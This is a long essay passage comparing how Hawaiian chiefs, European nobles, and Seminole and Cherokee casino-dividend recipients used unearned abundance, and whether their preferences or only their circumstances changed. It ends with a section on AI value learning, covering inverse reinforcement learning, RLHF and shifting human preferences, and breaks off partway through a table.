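Hawaiian chiefs also wanted to impress foreigners. In 1793 Kamehameha accepted china and cutlery from the British captain George Vancouver, along with cooking lessons for an attendant. One of Vancouver's officers reported that the king boasted he would now live like King George. Skwiot, in *To "Live Like King George" in Hawaiʻi and the United States*, interprets this as statecraft, because European governments were deciding which peoples were civilised enough to be sovereign, and a ruler who set a British table was claiming to be their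 equal. She notes that George Washington also ordered fine china in 1776 while preparing to defend New York.

Kamehameha also gained at home. He supplied Vancouver's ships for free and kept rival chiefs away from the captain, who came to treat him as king of the whole island. Liholiho's yacht is harder to defend as good diplomacy, since debts gave foreigners a hold over the kingdom. In 1826, under pressure from American naval officers, the government accepted responsibility for the chiefs' debts and made commoners deliver sandalwood to pay them.

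The chiefs had all along bought goods with sandalwood that commoners supplied without pay. The missionary William Ellis saw between two and three thousand men carrying it to the shore, tied to their backs with bands of leaves. A visitor in 1822 thought that the free labour had reduced the cost of producing the wood to nothing. The purchases are therefore weak evidence of how much the chiefs wanted the goods. A chief who ordered a billiard table used mostly other people's time, whereas a Cree hunter who bought a kettle from the Hudson's Bay Company had trapped for it himself and clearly preferred it to the rest he gave up.

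The sandalwood boom did not last. The trees take about a century to grow to a commercial size, and in 1824 a British naturalist could not find a single one in lowland Oahu. The price of sandalwood in Canton fell from about $10 a picul (roughly 133 pounds) in 1821 to $6.75 the next year and $5 by 1829.

### Nobles who worked at something

Some people born into these classes did useful work when they had no need to. Francis Egerton, the Duke of Bridgewater, built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and lived frugally while he paid for it. He became one of the richest men in England. Doepke and Zilibotti allow for people like him, since chance differences in patience would lead a few landowners to invest and grow very rich. But most landowners who had furnaces or mills on their land leased them out, and tenants made most of the farming improvements.

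The motives for sport, art and war are less clear. Landowners took up shooting, fox-hunting and cricket in the eighteenth century and yachting in the nineteenth, and many French courtiers served as army officers. Veblen would call all of this display, which makes his theory hard to refute. A man who hunts because he loves it may behave for years just like one who hunts to be seen with the right people.

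Science is harder for Veblen to explain. Émilie du Châtelet, a French marquise who gambled heavily at court, translated Newton's *Principia* into French and wrote a commentary on it. Henry Cavendish, the grandson of two dukes, inherited a huge fortune and lived so privately that he preferred to give his servants orders in writing. He used much of his house as a laboratory and measured the density of the Earth. He left important discoveries about electricity in his notebooks, though a man trying to impress people would have published them. Other scientists learned of them only when James Clerk Maxwell published them in 1879, long after Cavendish's death.

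Such cases are famous because they are unusual, so they cannot show how many nobles had similar interests. But they do show that some people with no material worries wanted something other than rank badly enough to spend their lives on it. Keynes blamed the failures of the rich on a lack of duties, ties and associations. Cavendish never married and avoided most company, but he regularly attended Royal Society meetings and dined with its members.

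## Casino dividends: the Florida Seminole and the Eastern Band of Cherokee

Members of some Native American tribes receive unearned income from casinos that their tribes own. Unlike the income of French courtiers and Hawaiian chiefs, it does not depend on ruling over anyone.

### Who gets the payments, and how much

Tribes are governments with authority over their own land, so states cannot regulate most of what they do there. In 1979 the Seminole Tribe of Florida, which now has about 3,000 members on six reservations, opened the first high-stakes bingo hall in Native North America. Congress set rules for tribal gambling in 1988. By 2004, 223 of the 341 federally recognised tribes in the continental United States ran gambling businesses. Few of these businesses are very profitable. In 2003 only 13% of them took in $100 million or more, and 22% took in less than $3 million.

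A per-capita payment is an equal share of gambling profits that a tribe pays to each enrolled member, whatever the member's job or income. About a third of tribes with gambling businesses make substantial per-capita payments. Across all tribes, the payments range from a few hundred dollars a year to more than a million.

The Seminole pay every member, including children, a monthly dividend. In 2001 their casinos made over $300 million, about $100,000 per member, though the elected Tribal Council spent much of this on public services and investments. The anthropologist Jessica Cattelino wrote in *Tribal Gaming and Indigenous Sovereignty, with Notes from Seminole Country* (2005) that dividends could modestly support most families. They seem to have grown a great deal since. Cattelino's *High Stakes* (2008) put the tribe's net gaming income at over $600 million by 2006, and Florida newspapers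 compared a member's yearly payments to a Harvard professor's salary.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in the mountains of western North Carolina, opened a casino in 1996. Half of the proceeds go to members in twice-yearly payments, and the tribe spends the other half on the community. Children's shares are held in a trust, which they can collect at 18 if they have finished high school and at 21 if they have not. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* (2024) puts the average payment since 1996 at about $5,000 a year per member.

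### What Seminole members said the money was for

Cattelino did most of her fieldwork in 2000 and 2001. She expected to spend hours each week in the casinos, but found few Seminoles there. Only twenty of the nearly 2,000 casino employees were tribal members, because many Seminoles had better jobs in the growing tribal government. She therefore studied the effects of casino money in households, council debates and public services.

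Parents were proud that they could provide for their children. They contrasted the food on their tables with the government rations they had once relied on, and their children's FUBU and DKNY clothes with the hand-me-downs that missionaries used to give them. The parents Cattelino described were comparing their children's lives with their own past, and the dividend alone could not put one Seminole family ahead of another, since every member got the same amount. Veblen would have called the designer clothes conspicuous consumption, and they may have mattered for a child's standing among non-Seminole classmates, as clothes did for the !Kung among strangers.

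Many Seminoles drew a moral contrast between dividends and the federal welfare benefits they had once received, although both were cheques that nobody had worked for. Cattelino notes the irony that many now depend on tribal cheques instead of federal ones. They saw a difference because the dividends came from their own government, after decades in which the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs had controlled much of their lives and outsiders had called them dependent.

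Several people compared dividends to the Green Corn Dance, a yearly ceremony that includes sharing out wealth. Seminoles had long expected leaders to redistribute the group's wealth, and candidates for office now compete over how to divide the casino money. Enga organisers also gained status by distributing wealth, but they had to raise or borrow their pigs, while a Seminole councillor distributes money that already belongs to the tribe.

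The dividends also raised questions about what families owed one another. Seminoles belong to their mothers' clans, and the clan had traditionally taught children how to be Seminole. The tribe now used casino money for language classes, festivals and a museum that opened in 1997, and some members worried that these programmes would weaken the clan's role. Parents also worried about teaching children the value of work when money came every month. Members argued more about whether the council shared the dividends fairly than about whether having the money was good.

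Many Seminoles told Cattelino they were relieved that fewer money worries left them more time for cultural projects. This is her best evidence on how they used free time, though she did not count hours. The museum is weaker evidence of what members wanted, because American law and public opinion press Indigenous groups to display their culture in order to keep their rights.

When Cattelino asked Seminoles how gambling had affected their lives, they generally talked about what the tribal government could now do. Before 1979 its budget was less than $2 million, almost all from federal grants. By 2001 it was spending more than $200 million a year, over 95% of it from the casinos, on clinics, police, a school, housing and the legal defence of its rights. She found in archives and interviews that the founders of the bingo hall had wanted to escape poverty and rely less on the federal government,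 so the wish for self-government existed before the casino money.

Cattelino's informants may have chosen their examples carefully, because outsiders were watching how they spent. Max Osceola, a member of the tribe, told her that in non-Indians' eyes "Indians can do anything they want as long as they don't make any money". Children once teased by classmates about welfare were now taunted about unearned wealth. Around Santa Barbara, California, non-Native people greatly overestimated the wealth of the local Chumash and underestimated the taxes they paid. Some critics said that casinos made Indians lose their culture. Cattelino points out that this assumes money erodes a culture more than poverty does.

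Some complaints had more substance. The head of the federal gaming commission came to Florida to press Seminole leaders about illegal gambling machines, and a newspaper columnist wrote that unchecked spending and a lack of accountability were also on the agenda. The tribe promised to rein in lavish spending. But the dispute was about how leaders managed the tribe's money, so it offers little evidence of what ordinary members bought.

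### The Cherokee natural experiment

The Cherokee evidence consists mostly of measurements. In 1993 E. Jane Costello and her colleagues began the Great Smoky Mountains Study of children's mental health in eleven counties of western North Carolina. They recruited 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13, including about 350 Cherokee children, and interviewed each child and a parent every year until the child turned 16. The casino opened after the fourth round of interviews.

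This allowed the researchers to study the effect of income separately from the qualities that help parents earn it. Cherokee parents received the money however hard they worked and however well they raised their children, while their non-Indian neighbours received none. Cherokee children also differed in how long their families had been receiving it. By 16, the youngest group had lived with the payments for about four years, the middle group for two, and the oldest group not at all. In simplified form, the researchers calculated

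effect = (younger − older Cherokee children) − (younger − older non-Indian children),

with each child measured at the same age. The second bracket removes changes that affected every child in the region, such as a better job market or a new teaching method.

Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) estimate in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* that the payments raised Cherokee households' income by about $3,500 a year during the study, or 15% of their previous average of $22,781. The payments started small and grew with the casino's revenue.

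The table combines these estimates with those in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010). A standard deviation measures how widely children's scores are spread. A rise of 0.21 standard deviations would move a child from the 50th percentile to just above the 58th.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the payments | Year of paper |
|---|---|---|
| School attendance | Almost 2.5 more days every three months | 2010 |
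| Schooling by age 21, poorest families | About one more year | 2010 |
| Minor crime at 16 and 17 | 22% less likely | 2010 |
| Conscientiousness | Up 0.21 standard deviations | 2018 |
| Agreeableness | Up 0.27 standard deviations | 2018 |
| Neuroticism | Up 0.26 standard deviations | 2018 |
| Symptoms of emotional disorders | Down 0.37 standard deviations | 2018 |
| Symptoms of behavioural disorders | Down 0.23 standard deviations | 2018 |

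### Work, school and character

Parents did not work noticeably less. A fuller 2008 draft of the paper on parents' incomes looks at whether mothers and fathers worked full-time, part-time or not at all, and finds no drop for either. Some estimates suggest that mothers moved slightly towards full-time work, perhaps because they could now afford childcare. The researchers did not record hours, so their data would not show a parent giving up overtime. The casino also created jobs, which might have hidden a wish to work less, although the results for children held up when the researchers accounted for how far each family lived from the casino.

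Cruder evidence points the same way. *Jackpot! The Employment Effects of Gaming Revenue Allocation Plans*, a 2018 student thesis, compares counties where tribes pay dividends with similar counties elsewhere. It finds no effect on unemployment and a slight rise in the share of people with jobs, but most of the counties with dividends contain many people who receive none. Akee, Spilde and Taylor report that over the two decades in which tribal gambling spread, more American Indian women joined the labour force and unemployment fell, though many other things also changed.

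The extra year of education appeared only among children whose families had been poor before the casino opened. These children also attended school almost four more days every three months. These gains are harder to interpret because students who finished high school could collect their own payments at 18 instead of 21, so some may have stayed for the money. The draft compares this part of the result to programmes that pay families only if their children go to school.

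The personality results also depend on the measure, which the researchers built only from parents' answers to questions designed to detect psychiatric problems. Children scored as more conscientious if their parents reported less lying, rule-breaking and trouble concentrating, and as more agreeable if their parents reported fewer arguments, less bullying and less temper. Parents who felt better about life may have judged their children more kindly. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the children themselves reported fewer emotional symptoms and more enjoyable time with their mothers. When the researchers compared children only with their earlier selves, the effects shrank slightly, and the effect on conscientiousness narrowly missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

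The rise in neuroticism is odd because neuroticism is a tendency towards distress, and the children had fewer symptoms of distress. A weak difference in neuroticism had already appeared at ages 12 and 13, before the payments began, so the payments may not have caused the rise.

Calmer homes are the best explanation for the improvements. Parents reported fewer arguments with their children and better relationships with each other, and said they more often knew where their children were. Fathers were about half as likely to be arrested. Children who started with the most problems improved most.

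It is less clear whether the children came to want different things or were simply better supervised. The fall in arrests disappeared after 18, when parents had less control, which suggests supervision. But Copeland, Tong and colleagues interviewed the same people at 25 and 30 for *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (2022), and found that the Cherokee group reported fewer risky or illegal behaviours than their non-Indian peers. After allowing for differences before the casino opened, the Cherokee group also had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety and half as many of depression. Their drinking problems and social relationships were no better.

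By then the Cherokee participants were receiving dividends themselves, and the tribe had invested heavily in local services, so childhood payments may not have caused the whole difference. Copeland and colleagues answer that, among the Cherokee participants, all of whom received dividends as adults, those whose families had received the money for longer did better. Those with two Cherokee parents at home also did better, but having two parents at home may itself have helped them.

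### How close the payments came to abundance

Before the casino opened, Cherokee households in the study had about $13,000 a year less than other households in the region. The payments closed roughly a quarter of that gap, so most of these families were still far from abundance. Costello's early results, summarised in a 2024 *Annual Research Review* of American cash-transfer studies, suggest that escaping poverty reduced children's psychiatric symptoms. Symptoms fell among Cherokee children whose families rose out of poverty, stayed high among those whose families remained poor, and were low throughout among those who had never been poor. These results are good evidence of how poverty affects children, but we can learn little from them about what people want once they have enough.

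The Seminole came closer to abundance, since a family could live modestly on its dividends. Some took jobs with the tribe anyway, and people who talked to Cattelino mentioned their children, their culture and their independence more than luxuries. But she has no household budgets to compare with what they said. The researchers who studied the Cherokee have no record of spending either, so they cannot say whether families bought better food, bought a truck or worried less about the rent.

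The two cases count against the idea that people who receive an unearned income soon give up work and neglect their children. They provide much less evidence about competition for status. Equal payments give members no new way to outrank one another, and neither study measured whether people spent their money to impress others. Both tribes also lived among richer neighbours and had long experience of American shops and advertising, so their wants were already those of people in a market economy. Cherokee parents kept working when they received $3,500 more a year, but that was not enough to let them stop, so their choice is a poor guide to what a family would do if its tribe paid it a million dollars a year.

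## The cases compared: did wants change, or only circumstances?

Each of the seven cases has its own complication, such as the small size of the Cherokee dividends. Because these complications differ, the cases are more useful when compared.

| People | Source of abundance | Who received it | What people did more of | How long it took | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalahari and Arnhem Land foragers | Wild food near camp | Everyone in camp | Resting, talking, visiting | No record of a "before" | Heat, poor returns and sharing also discouraged work |
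| Hadza, Ju/'hoansi and Cree in contact with markets | Trade, wages, tourists | Trappers and families near shops or visitors | Buying luxuries, holding on to belongings | One or two generations | New goods and outsiders' habits came together |
| Siane | Steel axes | Men | Ceremonies, exchange, fighting | About 20 years | Shells arrived along with the axes |
| Enga | Sweet potato | All households, but organisers gained most | Raising pigs, feasts, exchange | Two centuries or more | Growing population; motives known mainly from oral history |
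| Kwakwaka'wakw | Stored salmon, then furs and wages | Nobles, later commoners too | Potlatches | About 70 years | Epidemics left titles vacant |
| French courtiers, English landowners, Hawaiian chiefs | Rents, tribute, unpaid labour | A small ruling class | Display, sport, politics | From 30 years to several generations | They needed rank to keep their income |
| Seminole and Eastern Cherokee | Casino profits | Every enrolled member | Schooling and cultural projects | 4 to 22 years | Modest payments; members already lived in a market economy |

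The Siane, the Enga, the Kwakwaka'wakw and the upper classes put much of their gains into competing for rank. Foragers in camp and members of the casino tribes competed far less visibly. In both groups nearly everyone got about the same, so nobody could pull far ahead. The chance to compete may therefore matter as much as the wish to. Seven cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a fair sample. Anthropologists wrote so much about the potlatch, for example, because it was spectacular.

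### The same preferences at two incomes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. On this view, if a people starts to behave differently, economists should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

A small example shows how much this approach can explain. Suppose a man ranks outcomes by

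satisfaction = 0.2 × log(basics − 60) + 0.8 × log(status goods),

where basics means his spending on food, clothing and shelter, and 60 is the least he can live on. He has divided his income well when he could gain nothing by moving a coin from one use to the other. One more coin spent on basics adds about 0.2 ÷ (basics − 60) to his satisfaction, and one more spent on status adds about 0.8 ÷ status goods. The two are equal when he spends four times as much on status as he spends on basics above the minimum. So he sets aside 60, puts a fifth of what is left into better basics, and spends the rest on status:

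basics = 60 + 0.2 × (income − 60)

status goods = 0.8 × (income − 60)

| Income | Basics | Status goods | Share spent on status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 248 | 752 | 75% |

An ethnographer who visited people like this when their income was 70 would report that they cared little for display, and one who visited when it was 1,000 would report that they cared about little else, even though their preferences had not changed.

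The Siane, the Enga and the Kwakwaka'wakw all look roughly like this example. Siane men fit a more extreme version, since their gardens hardly grew when steel axes made the work easier. The example also implies that people whose income falls back to 100 should again spend 32 on status. Few of the cases include such a fall, but the western Enga come close. After they lost most of their pigs because of a cult, they made do with lesser goods until the herds recovered, as people with steady preferences would.

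Stigler and Becker also explain why the goods change. In their theory, households buy goods and combine them with their own time and skill to produce other things. One of these is prestige, and jewellery, large cars, furs, elaborate parties and a respected occupation are alternative ways to produce it. On this account, Kwakwaka'wakw nobles who gave away company blankets instead of furs were still producing prestige, only with different goods, and so were Hawaiian chiefs who showed off yachts instead of feather cloaks.

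Skill can make a stable taste look like a growing one. A woman who hears a lot of good music learns to get more from each hour of it, so she listens more, though she may value the enjoyment itself as much as she always did. Stigler and Becker use the same idea to explain why the young adapt faster to a new way of life. Older people have spent decades learning the old one and have fewer years left to benefit from learning another. Salisbury's customers partly fit this explanation, since Siane youths turned from beads to tobacco and salt sooner than big men did. But learning to like tobacco doesn't take decades. The theory better explains why big men stayed loyal to ceremonial exchange, which they had spent their lives learning.

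### When everyone spends more

The example so far treats status goods as things a man could enjoy alone. But status depends on what other people have, so the last term should really be

0.8 × log(his status goods ÷ his neighbours' average).

He cannot change the average by himself, so his best choice stays the same, and at an income of 1,000 he still spends 752 on status. His neighbours reason the same way, so each displays as much as the others, just as they did when each spent 32. They now spend more than twenty times as much, but nobody has gained any status. Their lives have improved only because their spending on basics above the minimum has risen from 8 to 188.

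If they all agreed to spend only 376 on status, their ranks would stay the same and each would have another 376 for food, comfort or rest. Nobody would cut back alone, because he would then have only half as much to display as his neighbours. Courtiers at Versailles were in this position, and so were Siane families whose bride-prices rose without bringing them more brides. Ju/'hoansi hunters avoid much of the problem by mocking anyone who brings home a large animal, which has roughly the same effect as an agreement to limit display.

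Suppose one man's income stays at 100 while his neighbours' rises to 1,000. His display falls to about 4% of theirs. He eats as well as before and his wants are the same, but he is much worse off. We can therefore explain the anger in Siane villages whose wives were leaving for richer places without assuming that people there had new wants.

### How preferences themselves might change

On the second reading, people come to rank outcomes differently as their way of life changes. Bowles suggests that economic institutions could cause this in several ways. They set people's daily tasks, and they affect which behaviour earns a good reputation and whom children take as models. They also affect how people see a choice. For example, someone who receives a service from the government may feel entitled to it, while someone who buys the same service may weigh its price against other things.

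His model of how customs spread helps to show why a new preference might last. A custom gains followers if it pays better than the alternative, and also if many people already follow it. In simplified form,

pull of a custom = *W* × (share of people who follow it − *T*) + (1 − *W*) × (how much better it pays),

where *W* is the weight people give to fitting in and *T* is the share of followers above which numbers start to help. Set both at 0.5. A custom that 80% of people follow then holds its ground even if the alternative pays up to 0.3 better. A custom that 20% follow has to pay 0.3 better than the alternative just to survive.

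The Enga may have gone through something like this with pigs. Ordinary households were reluctant to raise pigs at first, but once most did, even families that disliked the work brought up their children among people who admired large herds.

People who do well under new conditions can also end up teaching the next generation. Bowles cites a study by Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby of a Mexican village, where misfits in the old economy prospered in the new one and gained influence over laws and schools. Robert LeVine reported something similar from Nigeria, where people strongly driven to achieve rose to lead the schools as competition for advancement spread. The villagers who adapted best had not necessarily changed, but the population's preferences could still shift because different people were now setting the example.

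The historian Ian Morris argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that how a society gets its energy determines, in the long run, which values succeed there. In his account, foragers came to prize equality, farmers to accept masters and kings, and users of coal and oil to favour political equality while tolerating a fair amount of inequality in wealth. The cases fit this only loosely. The Hadza and the Kwakwaka'wakw both lived on wild food, yet only the latter had nobles. Stored salmon probably accounts for much of that difference, so a finer classification of ways of getting food might resolve the problem. The Hadza token game is harder for Morris to explain. Many participants took more than an equal share when nobody could see them, so even where a way of life favours equality in public, people may want something else in private.

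### Cases that strain the fixed-preference reading

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They ask readers to judge it by how much it explains, but its explanations of some of the cases are contrived.

The claim that only circumstances changed is most contrived for the Hadza who refused to swap their biscuits, since a participant could eat or resell one packet as easily as the other. A defender could say that people near the tourist camps had learned from trade to hold on to what was theirs, and did so out of habit. Stigler and Becker treat habit as a sensible way to avoid the effort of deciding afresh each time. But a habit that people follow even where it gains them nothing is a preference by Bowles's definition, so this defence largely concedes that wants changed.

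The potlatch revival after 1951 is also awkward for the theory that the potlatch was only one of several ways to gain prestige. By then Kwakwaka'wakw people could also win respect through schools, wages and churches, so one would expect them to choose a cheaper way. They may have wanted standing among other Kwakwaka'wakw, which no cannery wage could buy. That would fit the theory, but only if the good they wanted is defined very narrowly.

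The behaviour of the returned Siane labourers could reflect changed wants or only changed circumstances. They had learned what a pound note could buy, which is new information, and they had learned to smoke, which Stigler and Becker would explain, like other addictions, without a change in tastes. The Cherokee children are ambiguous too. If a calmer home made a child more conscientious, an economist can call conscientiousness a skill and a psychologist can call it a change in what the child cares about, and the data fit both descriptions.

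Henry Cavendish is a problem for the other half of the theory, which holds that people's tastes are much alike. He was as rich as almost any of the landowners who spent their lives on hunting and politics, but he spent his life measuring things in private. Even if the scientific skill he had built up helps explain this, it remains unclear why he chose to build up that skill when so few men in his position did.

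These cases are the exceptions. Among the Siane, the Enga, the Cree and the Hawaiian chiefs, new wealth and new goods explain most of what people did, and there is much less evidence that their preferences changed.

### Whether status matters everywhere

Case studies depend on which peoples anthropologists happened to visit. Larger comparisons are a partial check on this, although each measures something a little different from wants.

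*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) collects 288 results from 46 studies that compared men's status with their reproductive success. Some measured status by political influence, and others by things that tend to bring it, such as strength, hunting skill or wealth. Measures of reproductive success included number of children, children's survival, and marriages. If foragers were truly egalitarian, status should have made little difference to a man's reproductive success until people took up farming, and evolution would have done little to favour a desire for status before then.

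| Group | Correlation between men's status and reproductive success | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.18 | 64 |
| Gardeners | 0.17 | 108 |
| Farmers with ploughs or draught animals | 0.18 | 101 |
| Herders | 0.29 | 15 |
| Other male primates (dominance and mating) | 0.80 | 53 |

Status helped men to about the same degree whichever way their people got food. The higher figure for herders comes from few results and could be chance. The correlation across the whole human sample was 0.19, so status accounts for only about 4% of the differences between men. Rank matters far more for male monkeys and apes. One proposed explanation is that people depend on one another for food and gang up on bullies, which limits what a high-ranking man can take.

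Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* compares 90 human populations and finds that inequality in how many children people have hardly varies with how they get food. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, central African foragers who accumulate no property, popularity in gift games predicted which men had more than one wife.

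These results make it plausible that a desire for standing is very old. They do not measure the desire itself, since a skilled hunter might attract a wife without caring what his neighbours thought of him. The status figures also cover only men, and von Rueden and Jaeggi note that women may pursue status for different reasons. Results also varied between peoples with the same way of life. The Yanomamö and the Waorani both garden in the Amazon, but warriors had more surviving children only among the Yanomamö.

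### What earns respect

People everywhere might want status and still disagree completely about what deserves it. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) examined this with ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries, including China, Eritrea, Brazil and Poland. Participants rated how much each of 240 traits, acts and events, such as being strong, doing charity work or being unreliable, would raise or lower a person's reputation. Separate groups of Americans, who were not told the study was about status, rated how able and how willing a person described by each item would be to help or harm others.

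The researchers then estimated, for men and women separately,

status = *a* × able to help + *b* × willing to help + *c* × able to harm + *d* × willing to harm,

with every rating on the same scale. The values of *a* and *b* lay between 0.28 and 0.60. The value of *c* was 0.11 for men and too close to zero to matter for women, and *d* was indistinguishable from zero for both. Together the four judgements accounted for 90% of the variation in status across the 14 countries.

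Traits that suggested an ability to harm were also associated with higher status when considered individually, but they mattered much less once the researchers controlled for helpfulness. A strong man apparently gains respect mainly because others think he will use his strength on their behalf.

Enga organisers, Siane big men and potlatch hosts all fit this, since they won standing by giving. Courtiers and Hawaiian chiefs fit it less well, partly because the raters judged a person's reputation among peers, and a chief who can take a commoner's labour by force does not need the commoner's good opinion. Henrich, who helped devise the distinction between dominance and prestige, co-wrote a reply, *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich 2021). Most of the raters were also students with an average age of about 23, and none came from a small foraging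 or gardening society. The raters' agreement is still good evidence that the grounds for respect vary less than the goods people use to earn it.

Some standards for status differed between men and women. According to UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*, intelligence and honesty raised anyone's status in all 14 countries, but certain sexual behaviour raised a man's status and lowered a woman's.

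### Contentment with little money

Sahlins thought people who want little can live well on little. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) is a modern test of this idea. Interviewers asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The people lived mainly by farming, fishing, herding and foraging, and many were Indigenous. Only 64% of households received any cash during the study, so the team estimated incomes from the market value of what people owned.

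Average life satisfaction was 6.8, although most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a person per year. At four sites it was above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with an income below $4,500 a person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. However, Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder, and people tend to give lower scores on that question than when asked how satisfied they are. The gap was a full point in the latest survey that allowed a comparison, which would explain some but not all of the difference.

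Money still mattered a little, as a site with ten times the income of another averaged roughly 0.9 points higher. But differences in wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals, while a model that also included which village they lived in explained 35%. Family, trust, health or contact with nature might explain the differences between villages, but the data do not show which.

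Being satisfied is also not the same as having few wants. A woman can rate her life 8 out of 10 and still want a motorbike, just as the Hadza enjoyed their own food but preferred porridge. Not all the sites had plenty, and average ratings at some were as low as 5.1. *Happy just because*, an earlier study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral and warned that ideas of happiness may not carry over from one culture to another. The safest conclusion is that people can be content at very different levels of wealth, which makes it unlikely that everyone is driven by a desire for the same goods.

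### Whether people want unlimited money

Economics textbooks often say that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this with 7,860 people in 42 samples in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked participants to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose a lottery prize. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds, so participants didn't have to consider the work or risk involved in getting rich. Someone with unlimited wants should always choose the largest prize.

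Between 8% and 39% of people chose the maximum, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia most chose $1 million or less, according to Bain's own account, reprinted by ZME Science as *How much money do you need for an ideal life*. A country's level of economic development made no difference. People who chose the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power and success. They were also more common in countries such as Indonesia, where people accept large differences in power.

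The survey is good evidence against the simple view that greed is endless, but weaker evidence that people would stop competing once everyone was rich. Ten million dollars would put most people far ahead of everyone they know, so someone who cares only about rank could choose that amount and feel satisfied. The researchers did not ask what people would want if all their neighbours won the same prize.

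A second paper by Bain and Bongiorno, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (2024), uses survey answers that 11,865 Americans gave between 1975 and 1991. Respondents said which of ten goods, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin had concluded from the same survey that people's wants rise as fast as their incomes. Bain and Bongiorno used the full data and found that about a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer of them. Part of this result comes from the list, because someone who owned all ten goods could not name another.

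About half of the respondents in the survey also wanted a lot of money, and Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that this share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. He links the rise to cuts in public services, which left people more dependent on their own income. That would be a change in circumstances, because a family that has to pay for its own healthcare and old age needs more money to live the same life, and may want more of it without any change in its preferences.

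### Steady motives, changing goods

The desire for standing is the most stable motive in the evidence. People sought standing whether they had little food to spare or a great deal, and even the Ju/'hoansi need strict customs to hold the desire in check. The particular goods people wanted changed much faster. Siane men changed what they bought within months, and Hawaiian chiefs turned from cannon to carriages within a few decades.

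*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a summary of research in Bolivia, describes both old and new ways of gaining prestige. Tsimane men still gain it by hunting, speaking well and leading. They now also gain it by being good at getting market goods and dealing with people in town, so a man who once practised archery to gain respect may now practise Spanish.

Comfort is also a steady want, but people differed in how soon they chose it over rank. The Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi took readily to maize meal, while the Kwakwaka'wakw bought sewing machines and then gave them away. In the worked example, this difference would appear as a change in the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and there is no reason to think those are the same in every society.

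Recent survey data support the idea that wants vary between societies. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, analysed answers from over 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, people's well-being followed their national income rank more closely than the amount they earned. The link between rank and well-being was over three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least. It was about 80% weaker in countries with the most civic engagement.

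Rank may matter less in those countries because people care less about it, or because they can gain respect in ways other than earning money. Volunteers and club treasurers have a standing that does not show up in an income survey. The comparison is also between countries at one time, so it cannot show whether people in a country care less about rank as its civic life grows stronger.

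## Value learning when human wants may shift

An AI assistant that shops, plans and makes bookings for someone needs an estimate of what that person wants. Developers mostly get this estimate through value learning, which infers wants from choices, ratings or statements that people have already made. If AI then made food, clothing and housing easy to get, the assistant would be acting for people in conditions where it had never observed them. Some of the peoples in the seven cases went through a similar change, so their histories help show what the assistant might get wrong.

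### How a system infers a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function, a numerical score for every outcome, that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. Chatbot developers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

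Either way, the system needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the most common one, which is that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when the gap is wide:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(*b* × reward of that option),

where *b* measures how reliably the person chooses. Set *b* to 1. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's reward is one point higher. If they prefer it 88% of the time, the gap is two points.

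A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does not need the separate scoring model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this works. For any reward function, there is a formula for the best chatbot that stays reasonably close to its starting point. The change in the relative odds of two answers, from the starting point to that chatbot, depends only on the gap between their rewards. Developers can therefore fit the chatbot directly to the raters' comparisons, leaving the reward function implicit.

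Such comparisons are weak evidence of how people want to live. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless by a standard the developers have set, and a person's opinion of a chatbot's answer does not show whether she would work less if she were rich. Choices are also ambiguous evidence of what people want. Someone who likes tea best and always picks her favourite drink makes the same choice as someone who likes tea least and always picks her least favourite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second explanation.

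Most methods also assume that the reward function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and much of the recent work on changing preferences builds on that paper. But a system can go badly wrong even when the reward function does stay the same.

### One budget, many possible spenders

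The status-seeking man in the comparison of the cases spent 60 plus a fifth of his remaining income on basics, which came to 68 at an income of 100. A woman who needs only 20 to live on and puts 60% of the rest into better basics would also spend 68 at that income. A system that observed either of them might conclude that people spend 68% of their income on basics.

| Spending on basics | Income 100 | Income 200 | Income 1,000 |
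|---|---|---|---|
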